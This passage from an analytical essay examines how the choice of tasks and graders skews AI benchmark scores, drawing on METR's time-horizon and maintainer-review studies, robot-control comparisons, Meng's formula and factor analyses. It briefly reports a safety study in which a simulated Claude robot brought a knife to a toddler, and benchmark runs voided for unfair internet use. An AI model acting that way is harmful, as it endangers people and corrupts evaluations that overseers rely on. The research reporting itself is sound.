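The largest comparison is *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems and sells evaluations. It combines results from several robot benchmarks into one rating and compares that rating with scores on 13 coding benchmarks. Across 21 language models, the rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean the two orders were identical. The high correlation makes sense because these models control robots largely by writing code.

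With a correlation of 0.81, coding scores predict fairly well which of two very different models will control a robot better. They are less reliable for choosing between the leading models. Playground drew a trend line through the models released before October 2026 and used it to predict the ratings of newer ones. GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above its prediction and Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of getting the higher score on a benchmark.

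Playground's figures imply that the coding trend predicted the wrong order for these two models. The table shows their predicted and actual ratings and their results on the other tests. The ratings for Claude Fable 5.2 are approximate because they come from rounded odds.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot rating predicted from coding | 1,669 | about 1,730 |
| Actual robot rating | 2,051 | about 1,920 |
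| Simulated humanoid, successful attempts | 61 of 100 | 43 of 100 |
| Workplace jobs, floating grippers | 1 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Workplace jobs, robot body | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Rankings also differ among the physical tests. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the humanoid and in Playground's rating, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads on workplace jobs with floating grippers. With 16 jobs and one attempt at each, a difference of four jobs could easily be chance. It could also be real, because the models worked differently. Claude Fable 5.2 took about five hours per job on average and used 38% of its actions for programming and handling files, while GPT-6.2 Astra used none.

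Coding and robot-control scores can also improve at different rates. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by 7 points and the robot rating by 317. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the coding percentile rose by 20 and the robot rating by only 70. Playground believes that some developers have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though it says no one can yet identify the cause from public results. If developers are doing this, coding scores would become a worse guide to robot control, because the two skills would no longer improve together.

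A general score can also miss a new physical skill entirely. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index when OpenAI released it in September 2026, the same as its predecessor and five points below Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI promoted the model's ability to operate computers and make 3D models. People learned how well it could control a robot only after its release, when an OpenAI employee had it use a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge (Williams, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026).

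On RoboColiseum, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall, GPT-6 Astra scored 75.99%, and Gemini 4 Argon came last of four language models. GPT-6 Astra also ranks above Gemini 4 Argon on coding, so their order is as expected. But a specialised robot policy, which text benchmarks would not rank at all, beat all four models on general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring.

These comparisons cover a few dozen models at most, many from the same three companies, and mostly use simulated robots. They support using text scores to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to choose between two leading models for a physical job.

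Text scores are an even weaker guide to the level of performance. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written scenarios, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. But because the situations were the same in both formats, the comparison is unusually direct evidence that a result in text may not carry over to physical action.

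### Interpersonal skill

Benchmarks of social skill often replace the other person with a language model. In *SOTOPIA* (2023), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues had pairs of characters, each with private goals, act out 90 scenarios, such as bargaining over a price. GPT-4 then rated the conversations on seven scales, including how well a character achieved its goal, kept its secrets and preserved the relationship. With several scales, a profitable but ruthless negotiation doesn't count as a complete success. In the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 achieved its goals less often than people did.

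That result is for a model from 2023. The method is inexpensive and repeatable, but a simulated partner has no money at stake, doesn't get tired and may respond to arguments in ways that people wouldn't. Like a simulator with unrealistic water, a simulated partner could make a system look better or worse than it is.

Experiments with real people suggest that AI is good at one interpersonal task, persuasion. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), found that talking with a language model weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A low score on a simulated negotiation, or no score at all, would have been a poor reason to assume that AI was weak at persuasion. Language models learn from huge amounts of human argument and conversation, which may explain why they are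 better at persuasion than at physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

But persuasion is easier to measure than most interpersonal work, because researchers can compare survey answers before and after a conversation. A social worker trying to win a family's trust may not know for months whether it has worked, and the family and the social worker may disagree about whether it has.

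## How selection shifts an average score

Leaving a social worker's tasks out of a benchmark changes an AI system's average score only if the system would do better or worse on them than on the tasks that remain. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the size of the change.

### Meng's formula

Suppose that every task in the target population counts equally and that a system either succeeds or fails at each one. The error in the benchmark score is then

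$$\bar{s}_{\text{benchmark}} - \bar{s}_{\text{population}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population that the benchmark includes, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of success across the population, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ if the system succeeds at a share $p$ of all tasks. $\rho$ is the correlation across the whole population between a task being in the benchmark and the system succeeding at it. It is positive if the benchmark favours tasks the system can do and negative if it favours tasks the system can't.

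The formula holds however the tasks were chosen, because it only rewrites the difference on the left. Let $R$ be 1 for tasks in the benchmark and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The benchmark score is the population average of $R \times s$ divided by $f$, the population average of $R$. Subtracting the population average of $s$ gives the covariance of $R$ and $s$, divided by $f$. That covariance is $\rho \times \sigma \times \sqrt{f(1-f)}$, where $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ is the standard deviation of $R$, and dividing it by $f$ gives the formula.

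Suppose a system can do half of the 100,000 tasks in a population, and a benchmark contains 1,000 of them, so the sampled fraction $f$ is 1%. If the correlation between a task's inclusion in the benchmark and the system's success on it is only 0.05, the benchmark average is too high by 0.05 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.25. Here 9.95 is $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ and 0.5 is the standard deviation of success across the population. The system therefore scores about 75% on the benchmark, compared with 50% on the population.

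Here, even a correlation of 0.05 reflects strong selection for tasks the system can do. About 750 of the benchmark's tasks come from the 50,000 the system can do, and 250 come from the 50,000 it can't, so a task the system can do is three times as likely to be in the benchmark as one it can't. The correlation could not exceed about 0.10 even if the system could do every task in the benchmark, because the benchmark would still leave out 49,000 tasks the system can do.

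Meng also works out how large a random sample would be equally accurate. The answer is at most

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

which comes to about four tasks in this example. A random sample of four tasks would typically miss the true 50% by 25 points, just as the benchmark does. Adding another 1,000 tasks with the same three-to-one preference would leave the score at 75%, and the larger benchmark would still be worth about four random tasks. It would be much better than four tasks for comparing systems on the kind of work it contains, but no better for estimating success across the population.

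Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, people who planned to vote for Donald Trump were slightly less likely to say so, with a correlation of about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as answers from a random sample of 400.

Meng could calculate this correlation because the true election result was known. The survey data alone would not have been enough, because they included nobody outside the sample for comparison. The same is true of a benchmark, which contains only the tasks that were selected. Meng suggests using cases where the truth is known to judge what errors are plausible elsewhere. For benchmarks, the closest equivalent is a study that relaxes one selection filter and measures how much the score changes.

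### What a constant preference does to a trend

The three-to-one preference has a simple effect on odds, the ratio of successes to failures. If $r$ is how many times likelier a task is to enter the benchmark when the system can do it, then

$$\frac{\bar{s}}{1-\bar{s}} = r \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the benchmark score. The table shows the resulting scores for three generations of a system, first with a benchmark that favours tasks the system can do and then with one that favours tasks it can't do, as benchmarks filtered for difficulty tend to.

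| True success rate | Score if doable tasks are three times as likely to enter | Score if doable tasks are a third as likely to enter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 8% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 92% | 57% |

The true rate rises by 30 points each time. On the first benchmark the gains are 32 points and then 17, so progress appears to slow down. On the second they are 17 and then 32, so progress appears to speed up. A trend in percentage points can therefore be wrong even when the preference is constant, as it is here, while a trend in odds would be right. If developers increasingly train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, $r$ will rise over time and both measures will exaggerate progress.

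### Changing the grader

Meng's formula assumes that each recorded result is correct. If an automated grader accepts a patch that nobody could use, the score is wrong even for the benchmark's own tasks, and this grading error adds to any selection error. METR measured the grading error for software by keeping the tasks the same and changing the grader.

METR's *Research Update* describes an August 2025 pilot that used 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues came from METR's earlier trial, in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff read 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge.

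Four of those 15 patches passed all the tests. Only one of the four failed at the core job, but none included adequate tests of its own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on the whole job. In these cases the model saved perhaps two-thirds of the work, so a score of 0% is as misleading as a score of 38%. The estimates are rough, and both projects have higher standards than most software projects.

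In March 2026 METR published the larger study that used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified used GitHub's normal review tools to review 296 AI patches and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. METR told them to overlook missing tests because it had not asked the models to write any.

METR counted patches that failed the automatic tests as rejected. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues. They found that only one of the issues had a valid patch that the tests had rejected.

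The 24-point gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions has a standard error of 2.7 points. The gap depends on METR's adjustment, which divides every acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human patches, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment is reasonable if maintainers reject good AI patches by chance as often as good human ones. But maintainers might have recognised human patches that were already in the project's code, which would make the 68% too high and the 24-point gap too large.

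METR does not claim that the gap reflects a fundamental limit on what these models can do. Many rejections were for code quality problems, such as verbose code or not following the project's conventions, and METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of them. The newer Anthropic models had fewer of these problems. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, most of the improvement was in code quality.

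The results for individual projects are strong evidence about the level but weak evidence about the trend. In the table, standard errors are in brackets, and a positive number in the last column means test scores rose faster than acceptance.

| Project | Test score minus adjusted acceptance, in points | Difference in yearly gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18 (4.6) | −12 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23 (4.1) | 21 (7.6) |
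| pytest | 43 (5.2) | 24 (10.5) |
| All three | 24 (2.7) | 10 (5.5) |

The gap in level is large in every project, though its size varies widely. The difference in trend has the opposite sign in scikit-learn, and it falls to 4 points (standard error 12) when METR includes only models that led the field when released.

Even a well-established difference in yearly gains would be hard to interpret. From mid-2024 to September 2025, the test pass rate across the five models rose from 32% to 66%. If maintainers had always accepted half of the passing patches, the acceptance rate would have risen from 16% to 33%. That gain is half as large in percentage points, even though a passing patch would have been equally likely to be accepted throughout.

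The gap looks larger when METR converts the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 minutes according to the maintainers. The corresponding figures for GPT-5 were 39 and 2 minutes. These figures involve extrapolation, because most SWE-bench issues are of similar length. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling time is more than 13 years wide, so we can't tell from the horizons whether the trend differs.

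### Merge decisions in practice, and newer models

METR's maintainers made hypothetical decisions about old issues, and maintainers of working projects may decide differently. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 73.5% of the patches it studied, in which AI agents reorganised existing code. Many of the merged patches introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker, so these projects didn't always insist on tidy code. The submitted patches are also a selected sample, because people choose which jobs to give an agent and which results to submit, and they can ask for revisions. The 73.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent succeeds at a random job.

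Knowing that AI wrote a patch can also make reviewers stricter. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers about changes that had passed automatic checks. For newly added tests, 79.5% said they would be likely to accept a human's work without further explanation, compared with 61.5% for AI-written work. METR's maintainers did not know who had written each patch, so their decisions are a better measure of the code itself, but a less accurate guide to what would happen if a company submitted the same patches and disclosed that AI wrote them.

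The nearest equivalent of METR's study for 2026 models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and listed the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails any essential condition scores zero. Other patches get a weighted score that includes code quality, which a language model helps judge.

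One task asks for a new function that prints warnings, to be used throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so a test of the program's behaviour would not detect the difference. The patch failed the maintainer's conditions because a later change to the function could affect the first line and not the rest.

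In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The model and the grading method were the same, so the choice of tasks alone moved the average by 38 percentage points. Subtracting these scores from SWE-bench scores would not give a valid new grading gap, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks.

FrontierCode provides some evidence about the trend under stricter grading. LLM Reference, a site that republishes Cognition's results, lists a score of 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the hardest 100 tasks by October 2026. That score is for version 1.1, which gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The comparison with 34.3% in June is therefore approximate, but a rise of about 20 points in four months suggests that models are improving quickly at writing code that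 maintainers would merge. However, Cognition sells coding agents, and developers can now target this benchmark as they did earlier ones.

### Longer and messier tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a way to estimate what happens when a benchmark leaves out long tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues used 170 tasks, from choices that take a person a second to programming jobs that take up to 30 hours. The curve they fitted for each AI system has this form:

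$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person takes, $h$ is the system's time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. METR later estimated that $\beta$ averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A system with a one-hour horizon would then succeed at 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It would score nearly three times as high on a benchmark of half-hour tasks as on one of four-hour tasks.

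The longest horizon in the study was about 110 minutes, for o3, a model from April 2025. Horizons had doubled about every 207 days since 2019.

Task length explains only part of the variation in a model's success. METR reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025 with a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, attempted tasks of 90 minutes to three hours several times each. It succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone choosing tasks of this length could therefore get almost any score, depending on what else those tasks had in common.

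Kwa and colleagues tested one possible explanation, which they called messiness. They listed 16 properties that make real work harder than a typical test, such as a limited resource, a changing environment, or an irreversible mistake. Raters scored each task that took longer than about a minute, giving it one point for each property it had. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

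On tasks of equal length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Extending that trend to a research paper would predict a success rate roughly 45 to 95 percentage points below that of the average task, which can't be right when models already fail the average task half the time. The study therefore shows that messiness lowers success rates, but it can't be used to estimate the success rate on tasks much messier than those it included.

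Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. So leaving out messy tasks raised the average success rate without visibly changing the rate of progress. However, even the messier tasks were only moderately messy. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose properties that seemed to make tasks hard for the models of the time, so these properties may predict the failures of later models less well.

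A small experiment in the same study removed two more filters, low context and automatic grading. Three models from 2024 attempted five real issues from METR's code, and METR's programmers graded the results by hand. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's programmers on the issues they tried, because they had to learn how the code worked. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the METR programmers' times would. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a METR programmer less than five minutes, but the models never completed it in about 30 attempts.

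If that ratio applied generally, o3's 110-minute horizon would correspond to 6 to 22 minutes of work for someone who already knew the code. Five issues are too few to establish the ratio, but they show how much a horizon can depend on whose time is measured.

### Errors in level and errors in trend

These differences in level affect long-range forecasts less than differences in doubling time do. In one example, Kwa and colleagues start from o1, a 2024 model with a 39-minute horizon, and assume a doubling time of 218 days. On that trend, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, about 4.8 years after o1's release. A true horizon half as long would delay that date by one doubling, or 0.6 years, while a true doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

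Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the trend is unreliable too. He objects that METR recruited its human participants mainly through its staff's professional networks, had only about three successful timings per task, and paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work. Participants could also earn bonuses for speed and success. About a third of the tasks in the largest set had public solutions that models may have memorized. Witkin also says that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and that METR should have made this its main result. The 30% limit can't apply to the shorter messy tasks, since success on those rose by 40 points.

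He argues that specialists would change the trend because they would save more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose a specialist would still need a minute for a one-minute task but could finish an eight-hour task in 96 minutes. The range from the shortest to the longest task would then shrink from 8.9 doublings to 6.6. Progress would still be exponential, but with a doubling time of about nine and a half months instead of seven.

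The few direct comparisons suggest the opposite. On the issues from METR's own code, contractors took 14 to 18 times as long as METR's programmers on five-minute issues, but less than 6 times as long on a 20-minute issue. Similarly, SWE-bench Verified's estimates for people who know the code were about an eighth of contractors' actual times on the easiest issues, but close to those times on issues of one to four hours. If this pattern holds, using experts' times would widen the range of task lengths and make progress look faster. These comparisons involve only about ten tasks, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

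Witkin is right that METR's published interval for the doubling time (166 to 240 days) leaves out uncertainty about the human timings. METR did add random timing errors in a separate check of its forecasts, but these affect short and long tasks alike, so the check couldn't detect the kind of error he describes.

### Other kinds of work

METR's July 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks extends beyond software. The best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, science questions and mathematics contests. METR estimated that horizons for using websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. For some benchmarks it had only an overall score, so it assumed a $\beta$ of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

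A horizon 50 times shorter is only 5.6 doublings behind, so at four months per doubling, computer use would be about two years behind software. On OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, 75% of the failures examined were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks, so much of the gap there may have come from one weakness. METR notes that this might not explain the equally short horizons on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks.

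Faulty grading lowers computer-use scores, but by far too little to explain the 40- to 100-fold gap in time horizons. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) audited 150 recorded attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and found that 10.7% were successes and another 4.7% were on broken tasks. In one case, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations and was still marked as failing. If an agent scored 40% and none of its passes were wrong, correcting for these errors would raise its score to about 48%. With $\beta$ at 0.6, that would make its time horizon roughly 1.5 times longer.

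Driving differed in how fast the horizon grew. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled every 20 months, and at that rate a horizon grows about 3.5 times longer in three years. One that doubles every four months grows 512 times longer over the same period, so no fixed adjustment to a software score could predict both.

Driving was also the only field in which METR used data from actual use instead of a benchmark. Driving may be a slow field, so data from one company's cars isn't enough to establish that real use generally improves more slowly than benchmark scores. But METR raises a related concern about its other results, which is that benchmark makers may choose fields where they expect progress within months. If they do, a collection of benchmarks would contain too many fast-moving fields, and the similar growth rates in METR's comparison would partly reflect that choice.

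METR has since added less checkable work to its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents the new results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff did not consider any of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful. The evaluation-design result clearly shows how well late-2026 models do one kind of research work, but not how fast they are improving at it. The score on a test that counts only useful designs would stay at zero while the designs improved, until a model produced one that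 METR's staff could use.

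## How selection changes correlations between benchmarks

AI systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is the main reason to think scores predict performance on untested tasks. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. For benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. If success carries over from mathematics to coding, it may also carry over to work that has no benchmark.

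Selection affects correlations as well as averages. The correlation between two benchmarks depends on which models people test, and researchers can calculate correlations only for tasks that have become benchmarks.

### Extracting a general capability factor

A general capability factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across benchmarks. The best-known version is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that model $m$ gets the following score on benchmark $b$:

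$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. In the paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%.

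A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the actual scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only a few benchmarks, but two models with none in common can still be compared through a third model that shares benchmarks with each. The zero point and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them in its public index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

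One number per model, its capability, fits the data well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values account for 81% of the variation on average. Capability also accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. However, METR's time horizons also come from tasks that a program can grade.

### How much one factor explains

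Ho and colleagues assume a single factor from the start. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, can check how much of the variation one factor explains. It puts all the benchmarks on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. If $K$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at $r$, this first component explains a share of

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

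If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.71, the first principal component explains 77% of the variance in scores. This share also depends on the number of benchmarks. With correlations of 0.5, it is 63% for four benchmarks and 51% for forty, so a general factor looks stronger in a small set of benchmarks.

Published estimates range from about half, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025), to 90%, in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Estimates in between include those in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

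| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 | 24 | 69% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies that disagreed on the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac found one, which explained 66% of the variation across 591 models.

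Epoch AI's 2025 analysis also found a second component, barely larger than those that appear in random data. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, so Greg Burnham, who wrote the analysis, called the component "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their model's prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

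Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found a somewhat different second factor in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Four of the top five models on it were again versions of Claude, but it had coding and long documents at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. The first factor looks much the same in all these analyses, while the second depends more on which benchmarks the researchers include.

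Zeng and Papailiopoulos used two factors to predict missing scores. Given five known scores for each of 27 newly released models, they predicted the others with a median error of 4.83 points. Existing benchmarks therefore overlap a great deal. But the method needed scores from at least eight models on each benchmark in the table to learn how that benchmark relates to the rest, and an untested kind of task has no such scores.

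### The range of models

Correlations between benchmarks are higher when the models tested differ more. Almost any benchmark will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, so benchmarks will correlate strongly across a set of models that includes both. Epoch AI warns that this affects its own correlations, because METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, while some other benchmarks cover only about a year of releases.

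Psychologists call the reverse effect range restriction. Robert Thorndike, who studied pilot selection for the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, described a group of 1,036 candidates who entered training regardless of their test scores. The correlation between test scores and success in training was 0.64 in the whole group, but only 0.18 among the 136 candidates who would have passed a strict cut-off.

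Thorndike's formula predicts the size of the drop:

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation in the full group, $r'$ is the correlation in the narrower group, and $u$ is the narrower group's standard deviation on the first test divided by the full group's.

Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.90 across all models, and the standard deviation of scores on the first is a third as large among the leading models as among all models. Across all models, the first benchmark accounts for 0.81 of the variance in the second, leaving 0.19 unexplained. Among the leading models, the explained part shrinks to a ninth of its size, or 0.09, while the unexplained part is still 0.19. The first benchmark now accounts for 0.09 out of 0.28, or 32%, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.57. This calculation assumes a straight-line relationship with the same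 scatter at every level, so it works poorly when scores are close to 0% or 100%.

Both correlations are correct, but they apply to different comparisons. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.90 rank two models in the same order about 86% of the time. At 0.57, they do so about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A buyer choosing between this year's best models needs the lower figure. Similarly, coding scores had a correlation of 0.81 with robot control across 21 models, but put two of the leaders in the wrong order.

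To measure how much of the general factor comes from steady progress over time, Krakauer fitted a line through each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models that are unusually good for their date on one benchmark therefore tend to be unusually good on others, so the factor isn't just a result of mixing old and new models. But models released at the same time can still differ widely in size and training budget, which raises correlations in the same way.

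Krakauer also found signs that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on. Only four models in the later group had complete scores, which is too few to establish a decline.

### Shared test methods

Two benchmarks can also correlate because they test in the same way. For example, a model that is good at following answer formats gains points on every test that requires a specific format.

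In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to check whether scores mainly reflect the trait being measured or the method of measuring it. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. Suppose they test coding and legal drafting, each once with automatic grading and once with expert review. The scores mainly reflect skill if the two coding tests correlate at 0.8 and the two automatically graded tests at 0.5, and mainly reflect the grading method if those figures are reversed.

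Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this check for 53 models and 48 benchmarks of ability and safety. Model rankings on knowledge benchmarks often agreed as closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks as with rankings on other knowledge benchmarks. This could mean that one ability drives performance on both kinds of benchmark, or that the benchmarks share a method.

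To separate these explanations, Desai and colleagues compared how well a shared subject and a shared format predicted correlations between benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). The formats were multiple choice, free text matched to a stored answer, and free text graded by a language model. Both predicted a higher correlation, but the coefficient for a shared format was 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for a shared subject. When the researchers used only two format categories, tests graded by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared subject no longer predicted a higher correlation. These results may overstate the effect of format on tests of ability, because refusal depends partly on what developers want their models to refuse.

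Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that need human graders or more than one exchange with the model, so every test they compared was short and automatically graded. These two properties are the most important method the tests share, and comparing formats within this group can't show whether they raise all the correlations.

A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of the variance in every benchmark score comes from general ability, 30% comes from skill at short tasks with checkable answers, and 20% is specific to the benchmark. Any two benchmarks will then correlate at 0.8. If general ability also accounts for half of the variance in a long, open-ended task, and the task shares nothing else with the benchmarks, it will correlate with each of them at 0.5. Principal component analysis of the benchmark scores would merge general ability and short-task skill into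 one strong factor, because both contribute to every benchmark in the same proportion.

Evidence on whether human ratings rise with benchmark scores is mixed. Dhar and colleagues compared results on ARC-AGI puzzles with ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that models with higher puzzle scores did not always get higher ratings. But in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, which include LMArena ratings, every benchmark had a positive weight on the first factor.

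### Which models get tested

In 1946 Joseph Berkson, a doctor and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, pointed out that two unrelated diseases can appear related among hospital patients. Either disease can put someone in hospital, so people with neither are missing from the data. Berkson's effect can arise whenever inclusion in a sample depends on two things.

Suppose a company trains 100 experimental models. Half are good at coding and half are good at writing, and the two skills are unrelated, so there are 25 models of each combination. The company scraps the 25 that are good at neither and releases the rest. Among the released models, all the poor coders are good writers, but only half of the good coders are. The correlation between the skills was zero among all 100 models but is −0.5 among the 75 released. If the skills did share a common ability, this kind of selection would hide part of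 it.

Selection can also create a positive correlation if it leaves out most specialists. Suppose researchers test all 25 models that are good at both skills and all 25 that are good at neither, but only five of each kind of specialist. The correlation among the tested models is then 0.67, although the skills are unrelated in the full group.

The Epoch Capabilities Index excludes many specialists because Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. AlphaGo, which played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, would not qualify, and neither would a specialised robot policy. The rule is sensible for comparing general-purpose models, but it means the correlations describe systems whose developers wanted them to do many things. They do not show that skill at one task brings skill at another in AI systems generally.

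Developers can strengthen the pattern by publishing only their better results. A model whose worst scores are missing looks more evenly capable than it is. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report scores whether good or bad.

### Dropping benchmarks that disagree

Psychologists who design tests often drop questions that correlate poorly with the rest, because these questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked correct. Benchmarks can have similar faults. Desai and colleagues, for instance, excluded four benchmarks whose rankings were distorted by problems with answer formatting. But a benchmark can also correlate poorly with the others because it measures something they don't.

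Suppose eight benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.8, and two more are unrelated to any other benchmark. One factor explains 66% of the variation in all ten. If researchers drop the two as unreliable, one factor explains 83% of the variation in the remaining eight. The share rises because they removed the evidence about unusual tasks, not because the models changed.

The Epoch index can have a similar effect without dropping any benchmarks. If scores on a benchmark don't rise with the common factor, the fitting program gives that benchmark a shallow slope, so it has little influence on the models' capability numbers. Popularity can also filter benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used only benchmarks with scores from more than 100 models, and a test of an unusual skill will seldom be run on that many models.

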